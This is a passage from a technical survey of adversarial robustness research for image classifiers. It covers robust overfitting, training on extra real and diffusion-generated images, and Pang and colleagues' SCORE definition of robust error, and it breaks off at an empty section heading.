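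This shows that difficulty is largely a property of the images, but a hard image can still have a suitable label. Some of the hardest examples shown in the paper are difficult to recognise and may be mislabelled, which is a different problem. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) studied wrong labels. In its experiments, networks that memorised more of them became much easier to attack, while their ordinary error rose far more slowly.

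### Softer targets and their AutoAttack scores

To stop the network from becoming overconfident, Dong and colleagues added temporal ensembling (TE), an existing method for learning from few or noisy labels. For each image $x$ it keeps a running average $p$ of the network's past predictions on the clean version, and updates it once per epoch:

$$p\leftarrow 0.9\,p+0.1\,f(x)$$

The loss on the attacked image $x'$ then has two parts:

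$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)+w\,\|f(x')-\hat p\|^2$$

Here $\hat p$ is $p$ rescaled to sum to 1, and $w$ rises to 30 during training. Suppose the average for a cat image is 60% cat and 40% dog. Raising the prediction on the attacked image from 60% to 90% cat would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.41, but at $w=30$ it would raise the penalty from 0 to $30\times(0.3^2+0.3^2)=5.4$. The total loss is therefore lower when the prediction stays near the average.

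These are AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three runs:

| Data and training | Best, without TE | Final, without TE | Best, with TE | Final, with TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 47.85% | 41.62% | 50.37% | 49.36% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.86% | 46.73% | 49.40% | 48.77% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.61% | 23.40% | 25.27% | 24.55% |
| SVHN, PGD-AT | 46.61% | 38.24% | 51.44% | 50.61% |
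| SVHN, TRADES | 40.36% | 38.88% | 51.45% | 50.16% |

For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, TE raised the final score by 7.7 points, while early stopping alone would have recovered 6.2. TE's gain over a well-chosen checkpoint was 2.5 points for PGD-AT and only half a point for TRADES. The TE penalty works much like the one already in TRADES, which may explain why it added so little there. The 11-point gain for TRADES on SVHN depends on an unusually weak baseline, which scored six points below plain PGD-AT.

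Other ways of softening the targets worked about as well as TE. Dong and colleagues compared TE with self-adaptive training, which also uses the network's own predictions as targets, and with KD-SWA, which combines targets from other networks with weight averaging. In the single-run comparison, the best AutoAttack scores were 50.59% for TE, 50.42% for KD-SWA and 50.21% for self-adaptive training. At the end of training, the other two methods scored slightly higher than TE. TE had a clearer lead under PGD, which could support the paper's claim of better robustness.

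Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) later tested TE in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* and found a similar benefit on a ResNet-18 but a smaller one on a WRN-34-10. On the larger network, TE raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 51.94% to 52.88%, though accuracy still fell to 50.56% by the end of training. They were testing a rival method of their own, but the original paper's PGD-10 results also show more overfitting on the larger network.

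### Too little data, unsuitable labels or an unbalanced game

The theorem by Schmidt and colleagues suggests a simpler cause, too few training images. Rice and colleagues' results with extra images fit this explanation, and later runs with large sets of generated images showed no robust overfitting. But more images also make memorisation harder, so these results don't distinguish a shortage of data from the other explanations.

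*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021; not Yinpeng Dong's team at Tsinghua) used a better test, changing which images the network sees. It ranked training images by the probabilities that an ensemble of networks gave them, then trained on the highest-ranked ones. Robust overfitting decreased with these clearer images, even though there were fewer of them than in the full training set. The number of images therefore can't be the only cause of robust overfitting, although clearer images also make the task easier.

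Dong, Liu and Shang gave a more formal version of the label argument. An attack changes the probabilities that an ideal classifier would give to an image, but the training label stays the same. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this mismatch creates at least a minimum level of label noise. That minimum grows with the attacker's limit while the limit is small, and is larger for ambiguous images.

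They also tested the idea without adversarial training. They used an attack on an already trained robust network to perturb 5,000 images, then trained a new network on those images in the ordinary way, without perturbing them again. The new network clearly overfitted when the perturbation size was 16/255, but networks trained on the original images or on images with heavy random noise did not.

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the min-max game itself. In their account, the attacker and the trainer are evenly matched until the learning rate drops, when smaller updates let the trainer memorise details that it couldn't fit before. Suppose an attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a training image of a cat. If the network memorises the result as a cat, it learns to associate those patterns with cats. An attacker can then make the network classify a real dog as a cat by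 adding the same dog-like patterns to its image.

Their experiments support several steps of this explanation. They saw no robust overfitting unless they cut the learning rate, and it began immediately whenever they did. Larger cuts made it worse. They also saved adversarial training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Without a cut, the network later classified fewer than 25% of them correctly, but after a cut it classified most of them correctly. Classes that attacks had confused in one direction during training also became easier to confuse in the other direction at test time, as the explanation predicts.

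But Dong, Liu and Shang saw robust overfitting with a fixed learning rate in much longer runs, so cutting the rate may hasten overfitting without being necessary for it. For their largest network, robust test error began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. In their experiment with fixed images, no attacker responded to the network during training, so overfitting doesn't require a continuing game between the two. The experiment doesn't rule out the false patterns as a cause, because the fixed images contained them too.

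Varying the attacker's limit gives another way to compare the accounts. Wang, Li and colleagues found that robust overfitting was worst at a training limit of about 10/255 and weakened as the limit rose to 20/255. If raising the limit only made the labels less suitable, overfitting should have kept getting worse. The label account can still explain this result if the network has to memorise unsuitable labels before they do harm, since larger limits also make memorising harder.

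The remedies don't settle the question either. Dong, Liu and Shang replaced one-hot labels with a blend that gave 80% weight to the predictions of an earlier robust network. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.9 points to 0.25 while keeping the learning-rate cut. ReBAT, by Wang, Li and colleagues, lowers the learning rate by less and pulls the network towards the predictions of an averaged copy of itself. On a WRN-34-10, it scored 54.78% at its best checkpoint and 54.80% at the end. Pulling the network towards averaged predictions also softens the targets, so ReBAT's success fits both accounts.

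### Over-memorised examples and work up to 2026

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* that when robust overfitting began, the share of adversarial examples the network classified with high confidence rose suddenly. These examples mostly came from training images whose clean versions it also classified with high confidence, with an overlap of about 90%.

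In ordinary training, Lin and colleagues could separate images that had been easy all along from those that had suddenly become easy. Dropping the suddenly easy ones reduced the generalisation gap from 4.84 to 4.42 points, while dropping the others increased it to 5.57. An image can be hard at first and over-memorised later, so this result need not conflict with the Tsinghua group's focus on hard images.

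Lin and colleagues report that removing or altering confidently classified images also reduces robust overfitting. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, however, training skips or alters every image with a clean loss below 1.5, which corresponds to a probability above only 22% for the true class. This affects far more images than the ones that suddenly became easy.

*PRBench* (2025) describes a more mathematical treatment of the jumps in the gradient, a 2022 analysis by Xiao and colleagues. In this analysis, the worst-case loss is only approximately smooth, and the departure from smoothness adds a term to the generalisation error. The $2\varepsilon K$ in the Tsinghua theorem describes the same kind of departure. This could help explain why small perturbation limits cause less robust overfitting, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also observed at 2/255.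 However, a bound on the error doesn't identify which images the network memorises.

Researchers still haven't agreed on what causes robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews explanations based on the amount of data, the complexity a robust classifier needs, the stability of training and the order in which networks learn. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last one. The final network still classified the clean images correctly, but small changes to them could fool it. The paper attributes this to memorised noise that distorts the decision boundary around images whose main features the network has learned.

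## 2019 to 2022: extra training images, first collected, then generated

The simplest way to test the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues is to add training images and see whether robust accuracy rises. Labelling hundreds of thousands of photographs by hand is expensive, but in May 2019 two teams independently argued that the extra images don't need manual labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested the idea at Stanford and Berkeley in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, as did Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

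An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is accurate enough to label new images, and any suitable photograph can be used to train a network to keep its predictions stable under attack. Both teams therefore trained such a classifier, used its predictions as labels for new images (pseudo-labels), and ran adversarial training on the old and new images together.

This also works in the Gaussian model behind the theorem. Suppose a first classifier, trained on very few labels, is right about 80% of the time. Multiplying each new point by its pseudo-label gives $\theta^*$ plus noise when the label is right, and $-\theta^*$ plus noise when it is wrong. Over many points the noise mostly cancels and the average is about $0.6\,\theta^*$, which is good enough because only the direction of $\theta^*$ matters for a linear classifier. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example is enough when combined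 with a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones. So in this model, robustness requires many more data points but hardly any more labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion.

Irrelevant images make the method less efficient. Under the bound that Carmon and colleagues proved, the method needs four times as many points in total if half the new points are pure noise.

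### Photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images

CIFAR-10's images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures gathered through image searches. Carmon and colleagues took more training images from the same collection. Most of its pictures show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. They kept the 50,000 pictures per class with the highest confidence, but many of those labeled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

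A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES and these 500,000 extra pictures had 62.5% accuracy under a tuned PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts. The same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 alone, with early stopping, had 54.1%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.5% to 89.7%. Using only 100,000 of the pictures gave roughly half the gain.

SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled photographs, so Carmon and colleagues could test how much the labels mattered. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra photographs, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so almost the whole gain came from the images. Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell by less than ten points even when half the labels on the extra images were wrong.

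Some of the early gains depended on the attack used in testing. Uesato and colleagues trained a network with 200,000 additional pictures from the same collection. It led a TRADES network of the same depth by 5.1 points under a 20-step gradient attack, but by only 0.8 under a stronger multi-targeted attack. Their 106-layer network led by 3.7 points, though some of that lead may come from its depth. DeepMind's 2020 study of training settings provides better evidence that extra pictures help, because the team kept the network the same and tested it with strong attacks.

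The choice of images also mattered. When Uesato and colleagues used 500,000 extra images instead of 200,000, accuracy under the multi-targeted attack fell from 53.35% to 48.99%, lower than that of the network trained with no extra images. They blamed the larger number of off-topic images. Their filter ranked images by the confidence of a ten-class classifier, which had no class for images that fit none of the ten.

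A more serious concern is that the collection also contains CIFAR-10's test images, so a careless search could put them, or near copies, into the training set. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture within a fixed pixel distance of any test image, which eliminated about 13 million of the 79 million candidates. Uesato and colleagues filtered out near-duplicates with a different measure of similarity. These filters should catch exact copies, but a shifted or mirrored copy can be far from the original in pixel distance. Carmon and colleagues also used the test images to decide which version of their selection classifier to keep. That probably had little effect on the scores, but it means the extra data weren't chosen entirely independently of the test set.

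Even without any leak, the extra images come from the same collection as the benchmark, and few real applications have extra data from such a closely matched source. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and a Princeton-led team replaced the collected photographs with generated images. None of them were from Zhu's group. The best-performing generator was DDPM, which Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel had introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020).

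Training a DDPM starts with spoiling photographs. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $u$, drawn separately for every pixel value:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;u$$

The number $a_t$ falls with each step $t$, from nearly 1 at the first to nearly 0 at the last. When $a_t$ is 0.25, the photograph is at half strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so only rough shapes are visible. By the last step, almost only noise remains.

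A network receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between its estimate $\hat u$ and the true $u$. According to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), this simple loss gives better images than the more complicated objective it came from. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the photograph, because the equation can be solved for $x_0$:

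$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\hat u}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it computes $\hat x_0$, moves the current image a little towards it and adds a small amount of fresh noise. At first $\hat x_0$ is a blur, because almost any photograph could fit the noise and the best estimate is close to the average of all those photographs. As the noise decreases, fewer photographs fit, and the blur might become an animal, then a dog, then a particular dog. Because the noise is random, different runs produce different pictures.

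A network with the lowest possible loss on its 50,000 training images would be useless for generating extra ones, because it would only output copies. As the noise was removed, its best estimate would converge on one of the training images. Networks generate new images only because they don't reach that minimum loss, and they fill the gaps between training images with something that still resembles a photograph.

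### From generated images to a robust classifier

Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues at DeepMind were the first to train robust classifiers this way, in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, then studied the method in more detail, and Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, developed a similar one at Princeton, Caltech and Purdue. The method has four steps:

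1. Train a DDPM on the 50,000 training images and sample a large number of pictures.
2. Label each picture with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images. This is necessary because the DeepMind teams' DDPM had no setting for the class.
3. Select the pictures to keep. Gowal and colleagues ended up with 100,000 per class. Sehwag and colleagues also scored each picture with a network trained to tell generated images from real ones, and did better by keeping the pictures closest to real data than by choosing at random.
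4. Run adversarial training on batches that mix real and generated images.

With $\alpha$ for the share of real images and $\hat y$ for a pseudo-label, the loss that Gowal and colleagues give is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,\hat y)\Big]$$

In practice they used TRADES. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a batch of 1,024 has about 307 real images and 717 generated ones. These are their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack combined with a multi-targeted attack:

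| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | none | 400 | 54.44% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 2,000 | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 200 | 57.14% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 2,000 | 66.10% |

The first row is an average over ten runs with a spread of 0.39 points, so the gain of 6.3 points from a million images is far too large to be luck. The comparison is also fair, because the first two rows have the same architecture, loss and training length. The next 2.65 points are harder to attribute, since the run with 100 million images also lasted five times as long. An epoch here always means 50,000 images, whatever their source, so a run of 2,000 epochs draws 100 million images in total. Each generated image therefore appeared at most once on average, which leaves little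 opportunity to memorise it.

Wang and colleagues list similar scores from other groups. A WRN-28-10 from Rebuffi's team also scored 60.73%, after 800 epochs, and a WRN-34-10 from Sehwag's team scored 60.60%.

The best network scored 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% that DeepMind had reached a year earlier with real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. It needed far more images and longer training. But the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so its images avoid most of the doubt about the test set.

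Results on other datasets were mixed. A WRN-28-10 gained 4.1 points on SVHN and 2.5 on CIFAR-100. It also gained 5.1 points on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. However, the generator had trained on the full ImageNet, so the generated images drew on photographs outside TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, a ResNet-152 gained 2.3 points after 100 epochs but only 0.9 after 200, and a ResNet-50 gained 0.2. Longer training on the real images had supplied most of the benefit on ImageNet.

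### The puzzle of the missing observations

A generator trained on 50,000 photographs has no other source of facts about cats and trucks, because its output depends only on those photographs, its design and random numbers. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator first.

In their Gaussian model, generated data add nothing. The obvious generator averages the labelled examples to estimate $\theta^*$, then draws new points around that estimate. A classifier trained on a million of these points only recovers the same estimate, with the same errors, that the labelled examples already gave. If CIFAR-10 behaved like this model, generated data could not have produced the 6.3-point gain.

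The gain therefore suggests that earlier adversarial training had not used all the information in the 50,000 photographs. Work without a generator supports this. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached 60.07% on CIFAR-10 with weight averaging and altered copies of the training images, almost three points above the previous best without external data. The most effective alterations combined pieces of different images. Earlier researchers had gained little from such augmentation in adversarial training, so the improvement depended partly on training technique.

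Some evidence suggests that DDPM does more than copy its training images. Gowal and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 DDPM images among equal numbers of training images, test images and other DDPM images. They measured distance using features from Inception, a standard image network. The neighbour was a training image in 29.3% of cases and a test image in 29.2%. If DDPM had mostly copied its training images, the first figure would be much higher. For blends made with mixup, 90.3% of the neighbours were training images and 3.9% were test images.

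### When generated data should help

Gowal and colleagues give two sets of sufficient conditions for a classifier trained on generated images to match one trained on unlimited real data. Both sets require the ordinary classifier to label every realistic image correctly.

For a network of limited size, the other condition is that generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones. The result is true but almost trivial, and it doesn't explain why an imperfect generator helps.

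For a network of unlimited capacity, they replace this with two weaker conditions. First, the generator must have some chance of producing images in every region where realistic images lie. Second, it must never produce an adversarial example that fools the labelling classifier, because the wrong pseudo-label would conflict with the correct label of a nearby realistic image. How often the generator produces images in each region doesn't matter, because a network of unlimited capacity can fit every region separately.

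They offer this as an explanation for a strange result. For each class they fitted a Gaussian to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and sampled 100,000 blurry pictures from it. When these made up a fifth of each batch, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points. It also rose at every other proportion they tried in which at least half the images were real, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

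The unlimited-capacity argument doesn't convincingly explain why the blurs help. A Gaussian that gives some probability to every region of pixel space also gives some to adversarial examples, so it strictly breaks the second condition. Gowal and colleagues reply that random sampling is very unlikely to hit one. But a random blur is also very unlikely to land within 8/255 of a photograph in all 3,072 values, so a million samples don't come close to covering the realistic images. The blurs may instead make the network's predictions smoother in general, as the label-noise results of Uesato and colleagues would suggest.

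Their other tests partly support the conditions. Labels don't need to be very accurate, since the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% when the labelling classifier was right only 74.47% of the time. To test coverage, they used pictures from BigGAN, an older kind of generator, to stand in for real ones. The training images were 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN pictures, and they varied how many classes the BigGAN pictures came from. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN pictures rose with the number of classes, and with all ten classes the WRN-70-16 beat the ResNet-18 by 17 points. Coverage and network size clearly mattered, but the useful 1% came from the same distribution as the test pictures, whereas a generator trained on CIFAR-10 isn't guaranteed to match the distribution of real photographs.

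The comparison of generators is closer to actual use. Each row adds a million images from one generator to CIFAR-10. Coverage is the share of 10,000 test images that are the nearest neighbour of at least one generated image:

| Generator | FID | Coverage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.06% | 55.99% |
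| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.29% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.10% | 60.73% |

FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, ranks the last two rows in the wrong order. Coverage ranks all five rows correctly, but differences in coverage don't closely match differences in robust accuracy. Going from the Gaussian to BigGAN adds 27 points of coverage and 0.6 points of robust accuracy, while going from StyleGAN2 to DDPM adds 0.8 points of coverage and 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

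### Robustness and the distance between distributions

Sehwag and colleagues give a more quantitative account. They define a classifier's average robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier trained only on generated images, they bound its robustness on real images from below by three terms:

- its robustness on the generated training images
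- minus the drop from those to new generated images (the generalisation penalty)
- minus the change from generated to real images (the distribution-shift penalty)

Sampling more images can reduce the generalisation penalty but not the distribution-shift penalty. In their main theorem, they prove that the shift penalty is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real and generated images. This is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing each real image with a generated image of the same class.

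The proof pairs each real image $x$ with a generated image $x'$. If the nearest mistake to $x'$ is at distance $r$, then by the triangle inequality that mistake is at most $d(x,x')+r$ from $x$. So the distance from $x$ to its nearest mistake can exceed $r$ by at most $d(x,x')$. The same holds in the other direction, and averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

Training on the 50,000 real images involves no distribution shift but a large generalisation penalty. Generated images reduce that penalty but introduce a shift, so they help whenever the reduction outweighs the harm from the shift.

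Gowal and colleagues observed both penalties when they trained WRN-28-10 networks on generated images alone and tested them on new generated images and real ones. The shift from generated to real images lowered robust accuracy from about 95% to 43% with BigGAN, and from about 64% to 58% with DDPM.

The DDPM figures also limit how many of the errors under attack a shortage of data can explain. This network was trained on a million images from the same distribution as the generated test images, and it still failed on about 36% of those test images under attack. Some of them may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, but much of the remaining error is probably due to the network's size, its training or the difficulty of the task.

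The theorem guarantees less than it appears to. If the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the bound is informative only when paired images differ by less than about 8/255 on average. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is hard to estimate from samples. Even a four-layer network distinguished generated images from real ones with almost perfect accuracy for every generator they selected.

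They therefore used an easier measure, ARC, based on how well a network can tell real images from generated ones. They trained the network against an attacker that alters the images, and recorded how its accuracy fell towards 50% as the attacker was allowed larger changes. If small changes make the two kinds of image indistinguishable, the distributions should be close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line, and they report that it ranks generators correctly where FID fails.

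Their second theorem shows that the Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore proves that two distributions are far apart. The first theorem would need proof that they are close, which a small ARC doesn't provide. The evidence for using ARC to choose generators is experimental.

Neither account explains how a generator gets close to the real distribution from only 50,000 photographs. In the Gaussian model it can't, because the shift penalty cancels the benefit of the extra samples. With photographs, the difference most plausibly comes from the generator's design, which happens to fill the gaps between training images well. Schmidt and colleagues had allowed for this as one of the exceptions.

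## 2022: whether the accuracy cost of robustness comes from its definition

Training on generated images raised robust accuracy by several points, but robust classifiers still made more mistakes than ordinary classifiers on unaltered photographs. The network that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images had 88.74% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary wide networks reach 95% or more. Researchers disagreed about whether better data and methods could close this gap or whether it came from the definition of robustness.

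### The case for an unavoidable cost

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Each point in their model has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong coordinate and $d$ weak ones. The strong coordinate equals the label 95% of the time. Each weak coordinate equals $\eta y$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is about $3/\sqrt d$. A single weak coordinate is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging them cancels out the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time.

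An attacker who can move every coordinate by $2\eta$ barely affects the strong coordinate, but can shift the average of a positive point's weak coordinates from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, making them look exactly like a negative point's.

The classifier then has to decide what to do when the strong coordinate is $+1$ and the weak ones look negative. Without an attack, this is a negative point whose strong coordinate happens to be wrong, as it is for 5% of negative points. With an attack, it can also be a positive point whose strong coordinate is right, as it is for 95% of positive points. Nothing in the input separates the two cases. To have 99% clean accuracy, the classifier must answer "negative" most of the time, and it then gets most attacked positive points wrong. In general, if $p$ is the reliability of the strong coordinate and the clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$,

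$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof holds for any number of training examples, so in this model more data wouldn't help. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when there were many.

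The striped-line example from Zhang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. In both examples, the attacker can move an input to a point where the most probable label really is different. In the first model, even a classifier that knew the whole distribution would answer "negative" after the attack, though it would almost always be right on unattacked data.

### Two definitions of robust error

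In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues blamed the definition of robust error for the trade-off. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probabilities of the labels for image $x$, $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's prediction and $B(x)$ the set of images the attacker can reach from $x$. They write the usual robust error as

$$R_{\text{usual}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

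This compares the prediction at every reachable point $x'$ with the true label probabilities at the original $x$. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares it with the true probabilities at $x'$ itself:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

A network that predicts the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, the lowest possible value. Under the usual definition, the same network has a positive error wherever the attacker's allowed changes to an input alter the true probabilities, and a less accurate network can have a lower error.

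An example shows how much the definitions can differ. The inputs are spread evenly over the line from −1 to 1. The true label is 1 on a 0.05-wide interval at the centre and 0 everywhere else, and the attacker can move a point by 0.1. For simplicity, the example uses the number of wrong answers instead of KL divergences.

| Classifier | Clean error | Usual robust error | SCORE, counting wrong answers |
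|---|---|---|---|
| True labelling | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Always answers 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

With the true labelling, the attacker can push any point in the central interval out of it, and any point within 0.1 of the interval into it. These points cover a length of $0.05+0.1+0.1=0.25$ out of 2, so the true labelling's robust error under the usual definition is 12.5%. The classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only on the central interval, and no attack changes its answer, so its error is 2.5%, a fifth as large. Under SCORE, the true labelling does better, because the constant classifier is wrong whenever the attacker can reach the central interval.

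Pang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in one dimension, with 60,000 training examples and known label probabilities. A small network trained to minimize SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while the same network trained to minimize the usual error learned a smoother curve. They describe the usual definition as an "overcorrection towards smoothness".

### Changed probabilities and changed answers

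For real photographs, Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same under any change the attacker is allowed to make. Both definitions then give the same number of wrong answers, so Pang and colleagues could keep AutoAttack as their test. The assumption seems sensible at 8/255, but it rules out the line example above, the stripes and the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The rest of the complaint is about the label probabilities.

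Suppose an allowed perturbation can turn either of two equally common images into the other, and one has a 90% probability of being a cat while the other has 60%. A network that predicts exactly these probabilities has a usual robust error of 0.269, while one that predicts 75% for both has an error of 0.063. The usual error therefore rewards a network for ignoring a real difference between the images.

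But the smoothed prediction is still "cat" both times, so it doesn't lower clean accuracy. This is true in general with two classes. If every image from which the attacker can reach $x'$ is more likely a cat than not, raising the predicted probability of "cat" at $x'$ from below 50% to 50% brings it closer to all of their label probabilities, so the wrong answer never gives a lower value of the usual error there. Under the paper's assumption, over-smoothing therefore need not reduce clean accuracy if data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough. Unless the assumption is false, the several points lost on CIFAR-10 would have to come from limited data, the limits of the network or the training process.

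### From the definition to a training loss

Nobody knows the true label probabilities for altered photographs, so a trainer can't compute SCORE. Searching for the worst $x'$ by gradient steps also requires knowing how the true probabilities change with each pixel value. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to use.

They found a way round the problem by replacing the KL divergence with a distance $\mathcal D$ that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Theorem 1 then gives

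$$\big|R^{\mathcal D}_{\text{usual}}(\theta)-C\big|\;\le\;R^{\mathcal D}_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)\;\le\;R^{\mathcal D}_{\text{usual}}(\theta)+C$$

where

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathcal D\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_d(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The constant $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the attacker's reach, and it doesn't depend on the network. The upper bound follows from the triangle inequality. The distance between the true probabilities at $x'$ and the prediction at $x'$ is at most the distance between the true probabilities at $x'$ and at $x$, plus the distance between the true probabilities at $x$ and the prediction at $x'$. The first of these two distances is at most $C$ on average, and the second is at most the usual error.

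The upper bound means that reducing the usual error also limits SCORE, even when the true probabilities are unknown. The lower bound means that the usual error can be reduced too far, because once it falls below $C$, SCORE is at least $C$ minus that error. In the paper's one-dimensional example, $C$ was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps, and then SCORE rose while the usual error kept falling.

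Pang and colleagues offered this as an explanation of robust overfitting, while saying it wasn't conclusive. But robust overfitting raises the usual error on test images, and in their example that error was still falling.

The KL divergence isn't symmetric and breaks the triangle inequality, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. Plain distances worked badly in practice, however. On a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT, the best accuracy under PGD-10 across three learning rates was 47.8% for the ℓ1 distance, 52.7% for the ℓ2 distance and 53.0% for KL. Theorem 2 extends the bound to any increasing convex function $\phi$ of a distance:

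$$\big|R^{\mathcal D}_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)-C\big|\le\phi^{-1}\big(R^{\phi\circ\mathcal D}_{\text{usual}}(\theta)\big)$$

Squaring the ℓ2 distance gives the squared error, $\|P-Q\|_2^2$, which reached 54.6% in the same test.

The theory doesn't show that squared error is the best choice. The paper uses Pinsker's inequality, $\tfrac12\|P-Q\|_1^2\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, to bound the ℓ1 version of SCORE by $C+\sqrt{2R_{\text{usual}}}$, so ordinary KL training also lowers an upper bound on a form of SCORE. Squared error also doesn't remove the smoothing. In the example of the two cat images, predicting 75% for both gives a usual squared error of 0.045, lower than the 0.18 for the true probabilities.

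In practice, the new definition amounted to a change of loss function. PGD-AT still trains the network to give the attacked image its original label. For TRADES, squared error replaces KL in both the accuracy term and the penalty. Theorem 3 connects the two methods, but loosely. It shows that, for any distance and any penalty weight $\beta\ge1$, the TRADES error lies between $R_{\text{usual}}$ and $(1+2\beta)R_{\text{usual}}$, which is a factor of 13 at $\beta=6$.

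Squared error may help for a simpler reason. With two classes and a one-hot label, let $p$ be the predicted probability of the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the class scores has size $1-p$ for cross-entropy and $4p(1-p)^2$ for squared error. At $p=50\%$ both are 0.5, but at $p=1\%$ the gradient is 0.99 for cross-entropy and only 0.04 for squared error. Squared error therefore gives much less weight to images that the network gets badly wrong, including mislabelled ones. The memorisation experiments of Dong and colleagues suggest that this could be useful whichever definition of robustness is right.

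Two further theorems concern gradients with respect to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that a robust network's gradients look more like the object in the picture than an ordinary network's do. By Theorem 4, for small $\varepsilon$, the ℓ1 version of SCORE is roughly the ordinary error plus $2\varepsilon$ times the average gap between the gradients of the true and predicted probabilities of the correct label. A low SCORE therefore requires the predicted probability to depend on the same pixels as the true one. Theorem 5 gives a related term for training on images with added Gaussian noise.

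### What squared error gained

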